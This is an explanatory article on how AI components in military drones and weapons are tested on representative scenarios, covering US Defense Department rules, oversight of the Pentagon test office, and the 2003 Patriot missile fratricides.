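# Testing AI components on representative scenarios before military and security use

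## What it means to test an AI component on scenarios

Armed forces and security agencies build AI components into drones, boats, aircraft and command posts. An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data or from an AI model. One example is the software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video. Before the system enters service, its buyers need to know how it behaves in the situations it will meet. One way to find out is scenario testing, in which testers describe a situation (the setting, the actors, the sequence of events and the task), put the system into it in simulation or on a test range, and judge what the system does.

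Engineers can check much conventional software by reading its rules, but a machine-learning model has few rules they can read. Developers train it by showing it many examples and correcting its wrong outputs. A model that recognises objects in images may end up with hundreds of millions of numerical parameters that have no plain interpretation. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this opacity among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also says that small changes in the input can change the output, and that developers revise these systems quickly. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to try, and then decide how far the results apply to situations they haven't tried.

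### The stages of testing

Suppose an army wants a small drone that patrols a road, detects vehicles and reports them. (The drone and its figures are invented.) A camera sends images to the AI component, a detector that marks anything it classifies as a vehicle. Tracking software links the marks from one image to the next and calculates the marked object's position on a map. Navigation software steers the drone towards a better view, and a radio sends the report to an operator.

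Engineers first test the detector alone, by running it on stored images that were not used in its training and counting its mistakes. If 1,000 of the images contain a vehicle and the detector finds 940, it has missed 6 per cent. This component test is cheap, easy to repeat, and good at exposing a badly trained detector, but it does not show how the 60 misses would affect a patrol. The tracker can bridge one missing image, so 60 misses spread over 60 flights would hardly matter. But at 20 images a second, 60 consecutive misses would last three seconds, during which a lorry could cross a gap in the trees without being reported.

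Research on self-driving cars suggests that this gap exists in practice. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical tests, cites evidence that a driving network's average prediction error is a poor guide to its performance on the road, because nobody can trace in advance how small errors will lead to a failure. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares tests on stored data with tests in which the same kind of network does the steering. Many safety violations appeared only when the network was steering, and the researchers could not identify particular situations in which stored data would have worked as well.

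The engineers next run the drone's complete software, including the detector, in a simulated world, where each decision the software makes changes what the camera sees next. If the detector loses a vehicle, the drone may turn the wrong way and never find it again, a failure that tests on stored images would miss. Simulation is also safe and fast. The Department of Defense, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), envisages simulations that run faster than real time and cover trillions of scenarios. The weakness of simulation is that its dusk, dust and foliage may differ from the real thing in ways that affect the detector.

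Testers add hardware in stages. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the drone's own computer in a simulated world, so testers can see processing delays. A detector that needs 40 milliseconds per image on a workstation might need 300 on the drone's small chip, and a vehicle at 54 kilometres an hour covers 4.5 metres in 300 milliseconds. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar stage that adds the real flight controller, along with realistic sensor noise and communication delays, and lets engineers check how the drone recovers from hardware faults. Testers can then connect operators at simulated control stations. An operator who receives ten false reports an hour may stop reading them, in which case the system fails even though the detector works as well as before.

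Flight trials follow, first in an enclosed or closely controlled area and later over open ground. They expose the drone to real light, wind and vibration. Testers can also fly the actual drone while software feeds it simulated targets or threats.

The work up to this point is mostly developmental testing, which finds faults and checks the design against its requirements. An operational test checks whether the drone can do its job. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, describes it as a test with representative personnel, in conditions as close as possible to combat. A patrol unit flies the drone in an exercise, with its own radios and workload. The detector, timing and navigation might all work and the reports still reach the patrol leader too late to act on, which only a test with the whole unit would show.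 The study also found that AI makes the distinction between developmental and operational testing less clear, because developers keep retraining their models as conditions change.

No stage of testing can replace the others. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems explains that methods covering very many circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. It recommends alternating between the two. Large batches of simulated runs show where performance starts to break down, and the team conducts its real flights there, since a flight that was certain to succeed or certain to fail teaches little. When a flight contradicts the simulation, the fault usually lies in the simulation's models or assumptions, so the team corrects them and runs the batch again. According to Jiang and colleagues, however,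 many commercial drone makers rely heavily on real flights and skip the earlier stages because they lack time, money or equipment.

### From a situation to a test case

Engineers developed scenario testing largely for automated driving. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argue that proving a highly automated car safe by driving it for long enough would cost too much, and they propose deliberately varying the driving situations instead. They describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which can be applied to the drone without much trouble.

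Scenario testing starts with the operating domain, which is the declared range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the drone, this might be farmland by day and at dusk, with wind up to 12 metres a second. Snow and full night are outside this domain, so success inside it is not evidence of how the drone would perform in those conditions.

Experts first describe a situation within the domain in words, such as "vehicle partly hidden at dusk". Menzel and colleagues call this a functional scenario. A simulator cannot run a verbal description, so engineers translate each word into measurable parameters and give each parameter a range, which yields a logical scenario. Picking one value from every range produces a concrete scenario, which a simulator or a test team can run and repeat.

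| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | Value in one test (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun below the horizon | 0–6 degrees | 4 degrees |
| Share of the vehicle hidden by a hedge | 20–70% | 55% |
| Height of the drone | 80–150 m | 120 m |
| Camera angle below the horizontal | 30–90 degrees | 45 degrees |
| Wind speed | 0–12 m/s | 6 m/s |

The parameters may depend on one another. For example, a hedge hides less of a vehicle from straight above than from the side, so the largest hidden shares cannot occur at the steepest camera angles. Engineers can write such conditions into the logical scenario, along with any known probabilities for the values.

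A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it includes the expected behaviour. For the drone, the pass criterion could be to report the vehicle within ten seconds of it entering the camera's view, with a position no more than 20 metres off. The test oracle is the rule or person used to decide whether a run meets the criterion. In simulation, the oracle can be a few lines of code, because the simulator holds the vehicle's true position. In a field trial, the team must first put a satellite-navigation logger on the vehicle to record its true position.

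Oracles take more care to design than this suggests. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested how small drones switch between flight modes, and found that checking whether the drone had completed its mission was not enough. A drone that carries on and completes its mission after the operator takes over in mid-flight has failed. Their oracle is a decision tree that sorts runs into passes, failures and invalid tests, in which the intended situation never arose. Building it took considerable time and expert knowledge. When correct behaviour is itself open to dispute, researchers call this the test oracle problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) locates the problem in ambiguous cases that call for open-ended reasoning. A small version of it arises even when a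 drone has to identify vehicles, since two officers may disagree on whether a burnt-out truck counts as one.

The current international standard on evaluating scenarios is ISO 34505:2025. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published it in June 2025 for cars that can drive themselves at least under certain conditions. It provides a procedure for turning scenarios into test cases, each of which comprises the inputs, steps, test platforms and expected results for a particular test objective. It also provides criteria for judging scenarios, including how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is and how well a set of scenarios covers the operating domain. Because the standard concerns road vehicles, a tester of military drones can use its procedure but must supply the scenarios.

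The difficulty is the number of possible scenarios. With ten values for each of the five parameters in the table, one short phrase about a vehicle at dusk becomes up to 100,000 concrete tests. With other weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions added, the possible combinations could easily reach billions to trillions, by the Department of Defense's estimate. Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023), in *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, sample the ranges at random or on an even grid and then generate more scenarios around the values where trouble appeared. This finds weak spots efficiently, but it does not settle which selection of scenarios represents the full set.

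### Three meanings of "representative"

Testers usually want that selection to be representative, a word that has long caused confusion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, recall that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller counted six uses of it in 1979, including one that praises a sample without giving any reason. Two of the six matter most for AI. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can cover the population, with something from every group in any proportion. Military testers often need a further meaning, in which a set is representative if its scenarios are as hard as the hardest that users expect.

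These quickly turn out to differ. Suppose the drone meets vehicles in four kinds of conditions, and three teams each design a set of 100 test runs.

| Condition | Real sightings, per 1,000 | Share the drone reports | Proportional set | Spread set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, in the open | 800 | 98% | 80 runs | 25 runs | 0 runs |
| Daylight, partly hidden | 150 | 90% | 15 runs | 25 runs | 0 runs |
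| Dusk, in the open | 48 | 85% | 5 runs | 25 runs | 0 runs |
| Dusk, partly hidden | 2 | 40% | 0 runs | 25 runs | 100 runs |
| Expected score | | | 96% | 78% | 40% |

The three teams gave the same drone different scores, and none of them made a mistake. The proportional set gives a fair forecast of ordinary patrols, where the drone will report about 96 per cent of vehicles. It contains no hidden vehicle at dusk, so it neither covers every condition nor tests the worst case. The spread set covers all four conditions and exposes the weak one, but its overall score cannot be used as a forecast, and three quarters of its runs are easier than the worst case. The hard set measures the case that an enemy would choose and leaves the other 998 sightings in every thousand untested. Even a good score on it would not show that the drone can handle those sightings, because a learned component can fail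 on an image that looks easy to a person.

Part of the conflict disappears if the testers know the real frequencies. They can then weight the success rate in each condition of the spread set by how often that condition occurs, and arrive at the same 96 per cent. They cannot do this without the frequencies, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states more generally that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The miniature also breaks down as the conditions multiply, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note, because some combinations end up with too few examples or none. A hundred runs are enough to cover four conditions reasonably well, but would leave most of four hundred conditions untested.

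### Why defence is harder than driving

Makers of self-driving cars can at least observe the conditions their products will work in, because their test cars record real traffic as they drive. Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of more than two million kilometres covered by Baidu's test cars in Beijing over three years. Companies can also share what they learn. The University of Warwick's page *Test Scenario* describes the university's Safety Pool database as the world's largest public collection of scenarios for automated driving.

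An army has far fewer real missions to learn from, and none from a war that has not happened. Secrecy restricts the sharing of the data that exist, and manufacturers may withhold more as proprietary. According to the Department of Defense, realistic data on how an enemy will behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and adversaries actively conceal their plans and mislead observers. The column of real frequencies in the drone's table would then contain intelligence analysts' estimates, which the enemy's deception may have influenced.

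Opponents also react. Once they learn that a drone watches the road at noon, they move at dusk and park under hedges, and the rarest row of the table becomes the most common. A proportional set that was accurate in spring may be misleading by autumn. Other road users, by contrast, do not usually study a car's detector to defeat it. An army's own side also changes the conditions by finding new uses for its weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews worked out that adaptation themselves, but with an autonomous system the department expects testers to bear most of the burden of proving a new use.

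### What a passed test leaves open

Any AI component that stays in service long enough will meet conditions absent from its training data, which the National Academies committee calls a certainty. Most of those conditions will also be absent from the tests. Passing a test shows only that the system did not fail under those test conditions on that run, and it may still fail under slightly different ones.

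In simulations, Chambers and colleagues had an operator take manual control of a small drone during take-off and varied only the delay before the switch, with 20 runs for each range of delays. Every run failed when the switch came within the first second, 65 per cent failed when it came between one and five seconds, and none failed between five and ten. The cause was the mode the autopilot was in when the operator's command arrived. A team that always waited six seconds would have seen every run pass and missed the fault. This fault lay in the handover between flight modes, which engineers can inspect once they know where to look, but a failure in a learned detector may have no such explanation.

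To claim more than "it passed these tests", the army needs an argument for why the untested conditions should resemble the tested ones. For the patrol drone, it might argue that detection worsened gradually as the hedge hid more of the vehicle, with no sudden drops between the tested values, that the flights agreed with the simulation wherever the team compared them, and that the test runs matched the frequencies patrols had recorded. Each of these claims has its own evidence and can turn out false. If the enemy starts to use a new kind of camouflage net, the recorded frequencies no longer apply, and the old passes support a claim only about vehicles without the net.

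## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI before use

An army needs evidence to claim more about an AI system than that it passed certain tests. In the United States, written rules shape much of that evidence. The main text for operational testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which applies to systems that contain AI components or act on their own. Weapons also come under the department's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developmental testers can draw on the 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, which offers non-binding advice.

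The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It was issued by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent Pentagon office that judges whether new weapons work. Testers must answer up to four questions about a system: whether a unit can do its mission with it (effectiveness), whether troops can operate and maintain it in the field (suitability), whether it survives attack, and, if it is a weapon, whether it destroys what it hits. The unarmed patrol drone from the previous section would come under these rules if the US Army bought it through the usual channels.

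### Four kinds of data

Each programme needs a data plan, and the Department of Defense sorts the data in it into four kinds.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Shows how well the model is learning and helps engineers adjust its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measures the abilities and limits of the finished model | Developers and testers share it |
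| Independent test | Measures performance in operation | Testers only |

The validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the shared test data may as well. Sharing the test set lets both sides measure the model in the same way, but developers can then gradually tune the model to that set without meaning to.

Suppose the makers of the drone's detector train 20 versions, each of which really finds 90 per cent of vehicles, and score them all on the same 200 vehicles. Luck typically moves each score by about two percentage points. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will probably score about 94 per cent, and the makers will choose that one. Even without any cheating, four points of that score are luck, and on fresh images the chosen version falls back to 90 per cent. Versions trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces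 the effect, but a team may try hundreds of versions, which increases it.

This is the reason for having a test set that the developers never see. The operational testers keep it, together with a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints to help maintain the test data. The programme manager must also give the testers the model's technical specifications and training data. Without the training data, the testers could not tell whether an image in their own set was new to the model.

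The manual requires that the independent set share no instance with the other three. This rule alone is weak for video. At 20 images a second, a team could train on every odd-numbered image and test on every even-numbered one without reusing an image, yet the test would contain almost nothing new. To separate the sets properly, testers have to divide the data by flight, place or season.

The independent set must also use existing scenarios. The manual gives the example of the defence planning scenarios, in which the Pentagon describes possible conflicts in order to plan its forces, but it does not explain the requirement. A likely reason is that planners wrote those scenarios before anyone knew what this particular detector would perform poorly on, so nobody can have shaped them to suit it. Testers still have to turn the scenarios into parameters and values, because a planning scenario may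 name an enemy and a region but is unlikely to specify the height of the sun or how much of a lorry is hidden behind a hedge.

Finally, the independent set has to mix familiar examples with out-of-distribution ones, and allow for spurious or faulty inputs, such as a frozen camera image. The familiar examples test whether the model learned what its developers meant to teach it, and the unfamiliar ones test how it copes with change. The manual does not set the proportion of each, though it affects the overall score. If the detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles in familiar conditions and 70 per cent in unfamiliar ones, a set with one unfamiliar example in five gives a score of 90 per cent, and an even split gives 82.5. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar conditions would be more informative to a commander than either combined score.

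Similarly, the manual calls for "operationally representative" data but does not specify whether the data should match the frequencies of real use, its range of conditions or its hardest cases. Testers must define their own criteria for an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether combinations of features found in the field also occur in the test data. The second check would reveal, for example, that a test set has many images taken at dusk and many of half-hidden vehicles, but none of a half-hidden vehicle at dusk. The manual sets no minimum for either measure.

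### The model inside the system

Under the Department of Defense's manual, operational testing of an AI model "may include" tests of the model as a standalone component, but testing of the model inside the complete system "must include" several things, beginning with how the model interacts with the other components and with its users. This emphasis on the complete system fits the evidence from driving research that a network's score on stored data poorly predicts how the car behaves.

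Some compulsory items concern faults that a component test could not find. Engineers often compress a model to run on a small onboard computer, which can change its outputs, so testers must evaluate the trained model on the planned hardware or in a suitable simulated environment. They must also examine the consequences of errors. If the patrol drone misses a lorry, the error matters far more when a convoy is relying on the report than when a second drone covers the same road.

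Operators are part of the system under test. Evaluators assess whether operators can predict what the system will do, including in conditions it wasn't built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual envisages both physiological and cognitive measurements of operators. In tests of survivability and lethality, known as live fire testing, teams must also attack the AI itself, for example by corrupting its training data or altering inputs to deceive it.

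Training involves chance, so retraining on the same data can produce a different model, and a good score for one version is only limited evidence about the next. Testers therefore have to record when and how often developers retrain the model, and which earlier results still apply. Programme managers must decide in advance which events after delivery, such as the addition of a new sensor or a change in the enemy's equipment, will trigger new tests.

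### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers. The December 2024 version does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The Department of Defense says these test procedures are most mature for supervised learning and promises to update the manual when procedures for the other two mature.

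The exclusion has a sensible reason. A detector's output about a vehicle is right or wrong, so a tester can count the errors, but a reinforcement-learning pilot or an agent that drafts an operations order may have many acceptable answers. The list of four datasets also fits neither system very well, since a model that learns by acting in a simulator has no fixed set of labelled training images. Such systems are still subject to operational testing, which has its own general instruction, but this manual gives testers no AI-specific procedure for them. The boundary seems to have been hard to maintain even within the manual, since test plans must account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

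The gap has mattered more since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Those models are generative, so the order speeds up the adoption of a kind of AI that the 2024 text set aside for later.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

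Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the patrol drone when it only looks for lorries. If the army mounts a missile on the drone and lets the software decide what to fire at, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon system, which the Department of Defense defines as a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. If an operator picks each target instead, the armed drone is semi-autonomous, and the directive's testing rules still apply.

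Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must give the same confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or consult the operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

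To fully meet the directive's wording about adaptive adversaries, a test would need people who play the enemy, see how the weapon behaves and have time to respond. A difficult scenario is not enough if it is fixed before the trial. Testers could park every lorry under a hedge at dusk, but the drone would not face an opponent who watches the first day's flights and changes his behaviour on the second. The directive does not prescribe how to run such a test or specify how many rounds of adaptation would be enough.

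The directive's definition of failure is unusually helpful for writing a test oracle. Failure includes the effects of jamming, decoys, other enemy action and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A drone that fires at an inflatable tank has therefore failed, even if each component worked as designed. The directive also calls for an acceptably low risk of unintended engagements "while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon cannot meet the standard simply by never firing.

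The directive sets no minimum thresholds for acceptable risk and reliability, but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on them. The omission is understandable in a policy that covers everything from loitering munitions to ship defences. However, it means two programmes could both honestly report "sufficient confidence" based on very different amounts of evidence.

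#### Retesting after changes

The rules on changes to a system are more concrete. After the first operational test, the responsible service collects data from the system as the test office directs, and checks that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Where feasible, testers use automated tools, which make it practical to repeat many earlier tests after each software update. They also look for new operating states, such as an added flight mode, and test each one separately if the test office directs them to. If a change affects how the system is allowed to switch between states, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

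Those switches between modes deserve attention because Chambers and colleagues found a take-off fault in one of them when testing their small drones. Testing each mode by itself could easily have missed it.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. The requirement implies that some faults will appear only in the field. It also creates work, because somebody has to test every quick correction.

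#### Review by senior officials

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Before the second approval, the officials verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how troops use the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered.

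Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and target objects such as missiles rather than people. These weapons must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks attached to them, but not the testing requirement. In practice, waiving the review may still weaken that requirement, because it removes the point at which someone outside the programme asks to see the results.

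### The update ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version, though the department may have finished one without announcing it. Retired general Jack Shanahan, a veteran of such policy work, told Breaking Defense that three months would be enough for modest changes, but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time.

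The White House memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing to assure this. It gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Officials would review these before publication "where appropriate", and the methods may be classified, so the public may never see them. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

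The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which could change what testers do. Directive 3000.09 is narrower. It repeats the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which AI capabilities have well-defined uses and are tested within those uses. The patrol drone's operating domain covers farmland by day and at dusk, so the directive's rule would let the army leave out snow and full night. Under the memorandum's definition, testers would need to know what the drone does when a mission runs late and darkness falls. The drone would not necessarily have to keep finding vehicles. If it recognised the dark, stopped reporting and flew home, it would arguably satisfy both documents.

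Much of the discussion of the update outside government has been about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argues for updating them. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and directs other weapons. They say that readers of the directive still picture a drone or a missile. The definition also matters for testing, because if targeting software counts as a weapon, its owners have to show that it works against an enemy who adapts, which a trial of the missile alone would not show.

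Congress may put the review process into law. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would do this and specify criteria for testing. The bill would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers badly lack such a shared record of what goes wrong in use. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's path through Congress was uncertain.

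### Building the evidence in stages

The manual and the directive state what testers must establish, and the 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems explains how to establish it. Its central advice is to treat testing as building an argument. The Department of Defense says no single method can produce enough evidence, so the team combines results from many methods into one case that a certifying official can accept or reject.

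Before there is anything to test, the team uses the mission to write down which decisions the system has to make, what it must know to make them, how to recognise a good decision and under which conditions it will have to decide. For the patrol drone, one such decision is whether to leave the road and follow a vehicle. Testers need to be present at this stage because they can't measure performance against a requirement such as "follow suspicious vehicles".

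The team then alternates between cheap and accurate tests, starting with a small part of the system, such as the detector and the camera that feeds it. When the two kinds of test give similar results, the team expands the part being tested. It might add the rest of the software the drone uses to perceive its surroundings, then test the whole drone, and finally a group of drones working together. At each step, the team uses earlier results to help choose the new test conditions.

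Two of the less familiar methods examine the software without flying it through a scenario. Automated tools search the source code for inputs that would lead to an unacceptable decision, and mathematicians try to prove that a formal model of the algorithm stays within certain limits. A proof covers every case the model describes, which no number of flights can do, but it doesn't cover anything the model omits. The guidebook also allows weaker evidence for the AI when the aircraft carries a proven safety monitor that can overrule it.

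The guidebook acknowledges that components can work well separately but behave unexpectedly together. Integration tests may not reveal this until the system is used in a complex real environment. Building up from parts also takes more time, expertise and data handling than older methods. The department says savings on later repairs will probably outweigh the cost, but it gives no figures.

#### How much testing is enough

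The guidebook divides test adequacy into quality and quantity. Quality is how realistic each test is, and quantity is having enough different tests to describe the system across its conditions. Repeating one test a thousand times shows how much the result varies by chance, but almost nothing about other conditions. Testing across conditions also differs from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because a detector can run every line of its code on a single photograph.

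Machine learning makes the number of possible test cases harder to manage. Testers can drop an unguided bomb in light and strong winds, then use physics to calculate where it would land in a moderate wind. A learned component may have no theory that predicts its output between two tested points, so the Department of Defense calls for comprehensive tests of the complete system. With billions or trillions of possible combinations of conditions, such testing is feasible only if testers find a defensible way to choose a small number of cases.

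The guidebook's main solution is statistical design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions together according to a plan. Pentagon regulations already require this kind of scientific test design. For the patrol drone, testers might vary light, cover, camera angle, height and wind, each with an easy and a hard setting. Testing every combination of these five conditions would take 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 flights. A standard design selects 16 of them, just enough to estimate the average result, the effect of each condition and the joint effect of each of the ten pairs (1 + 5 + 10 = 16). The team would need some repeat flights to separate these effects from chance.

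The saving depends on the assumption that the effect of three conditions together can be predicted from their effects singly and in pairs. Suppose the detector fails only when dusk, a hedge and a shallow camera angle coincide. In this design, part of the resulting drop in performance would appear as a joint effect of height and wind, and engineers could spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist. Testing only two settings per condition would also miss a sudden drop between them. The guidebook recommends testing in sequence, so that each round can follow up odd results from the last, and using automated searches to find the boundaries where performance collapses.

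None of these rules sets a numerical threshold at which testing may stop. The guidebook explicitly states that it does not claim its methods are sufficient to guarantee success. A programme manager with a fixed budget and a delivery date therefore has considerable discretion over how much to test, and the outcome depends on who reviews the plan.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It is broader than the American manual, with rules on ethics, safety and governance as well as testing, and it gives responsibility to designated senior officers across the ministry. The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU members, followed in 2025 with a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. The white paper is guidance, and national governments still decide how to test their weapons.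 The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Who checks

The office that wrote the manual does much of the outside checking in the United States. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that had failed its tests. Its director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The Department of Defense has the office approve operational test plans for the autonomous weapons that the office oversees, and judge whether each weapon has met the standard for realistic testing.

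On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum, he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Democratic members of Congress complained in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the Pentagon had never supplied the analysis behind the decision or that figure.

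The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concludes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the Pentagon test office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff who follow individual programmes told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. When the Pentagon stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that managed the test office's raw test data, access to the data suffered for about two months.

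The members' letter also cites audit figures showing that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. There were roughly two programmes per civilian position before the cuts and nearly six after, though this crude ratio ignores military staff and the differences between programmes. The cuts may not explain the whole change in the list, since GAO says several factors contributed.

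The letter overstates one finding. It says the auditors concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO's summary attributes that view to the office's staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in its size. The auditors themselves found that the cuts limit how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely. The audit also covers weapons in general, not AI specifically. Still, the manual calls for specialists who can examine training data, question a developer's statistics and build a secret test set, and an office whose staff are already covering unfamiliar fields will find that work harder to supervise.

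Oversight is especially weak for programmes that use the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's quicker route for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to the letter, only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the office's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons on every route, so they must still be tested. But if a drone programme is off the list, there may be nobody outside its own service checking whether the enemy in its trials was allowed to adapt. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether explicit requirements are needed to bring such programmes under the office's oversight.

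The office seems likely to remain under pressure. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the office was analysing its own workload in June. Yet Liang reports that the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate's draft bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

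Outsiders have also lost a way to follow the office's work, because by 31 July 2026 it had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the removal on 31 August, along with the Pentagon's position that the cuts to the office save money. Saving money does little to explain why the office took down reports it had already written. The legal position is less clear than the critics suggest, because the passage of law they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress and does not mention publication online. The critics base their case for public release on Congress's intent and more than 40 years of practice.

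## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery is an air-defence unit with a radar, a control van and missile launchers. Its computer classified objects on the radar using rules that engineers had written by hand. The case is still relevant to testing AI components because the Patriot crews had about a minute at most to overrule the computer's classification of a target, and they would have faced the same problem if it had used machine learning. A learned classifier would probably be harder to test, since investigators could at least read Patriot's criteria and see why the Tornado had met them.

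Patriot's task in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

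The computer had compared the aircraft's flight profile with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment would have prevented the classification. With IFF, a ground unit sends a radio signal and a device on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and received no answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that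 might not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF but did not know they needed it.

All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a failed power supply might have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

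According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later moment. The difference matters because the British board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The US investigation found no negligence and blamed the failed IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules.

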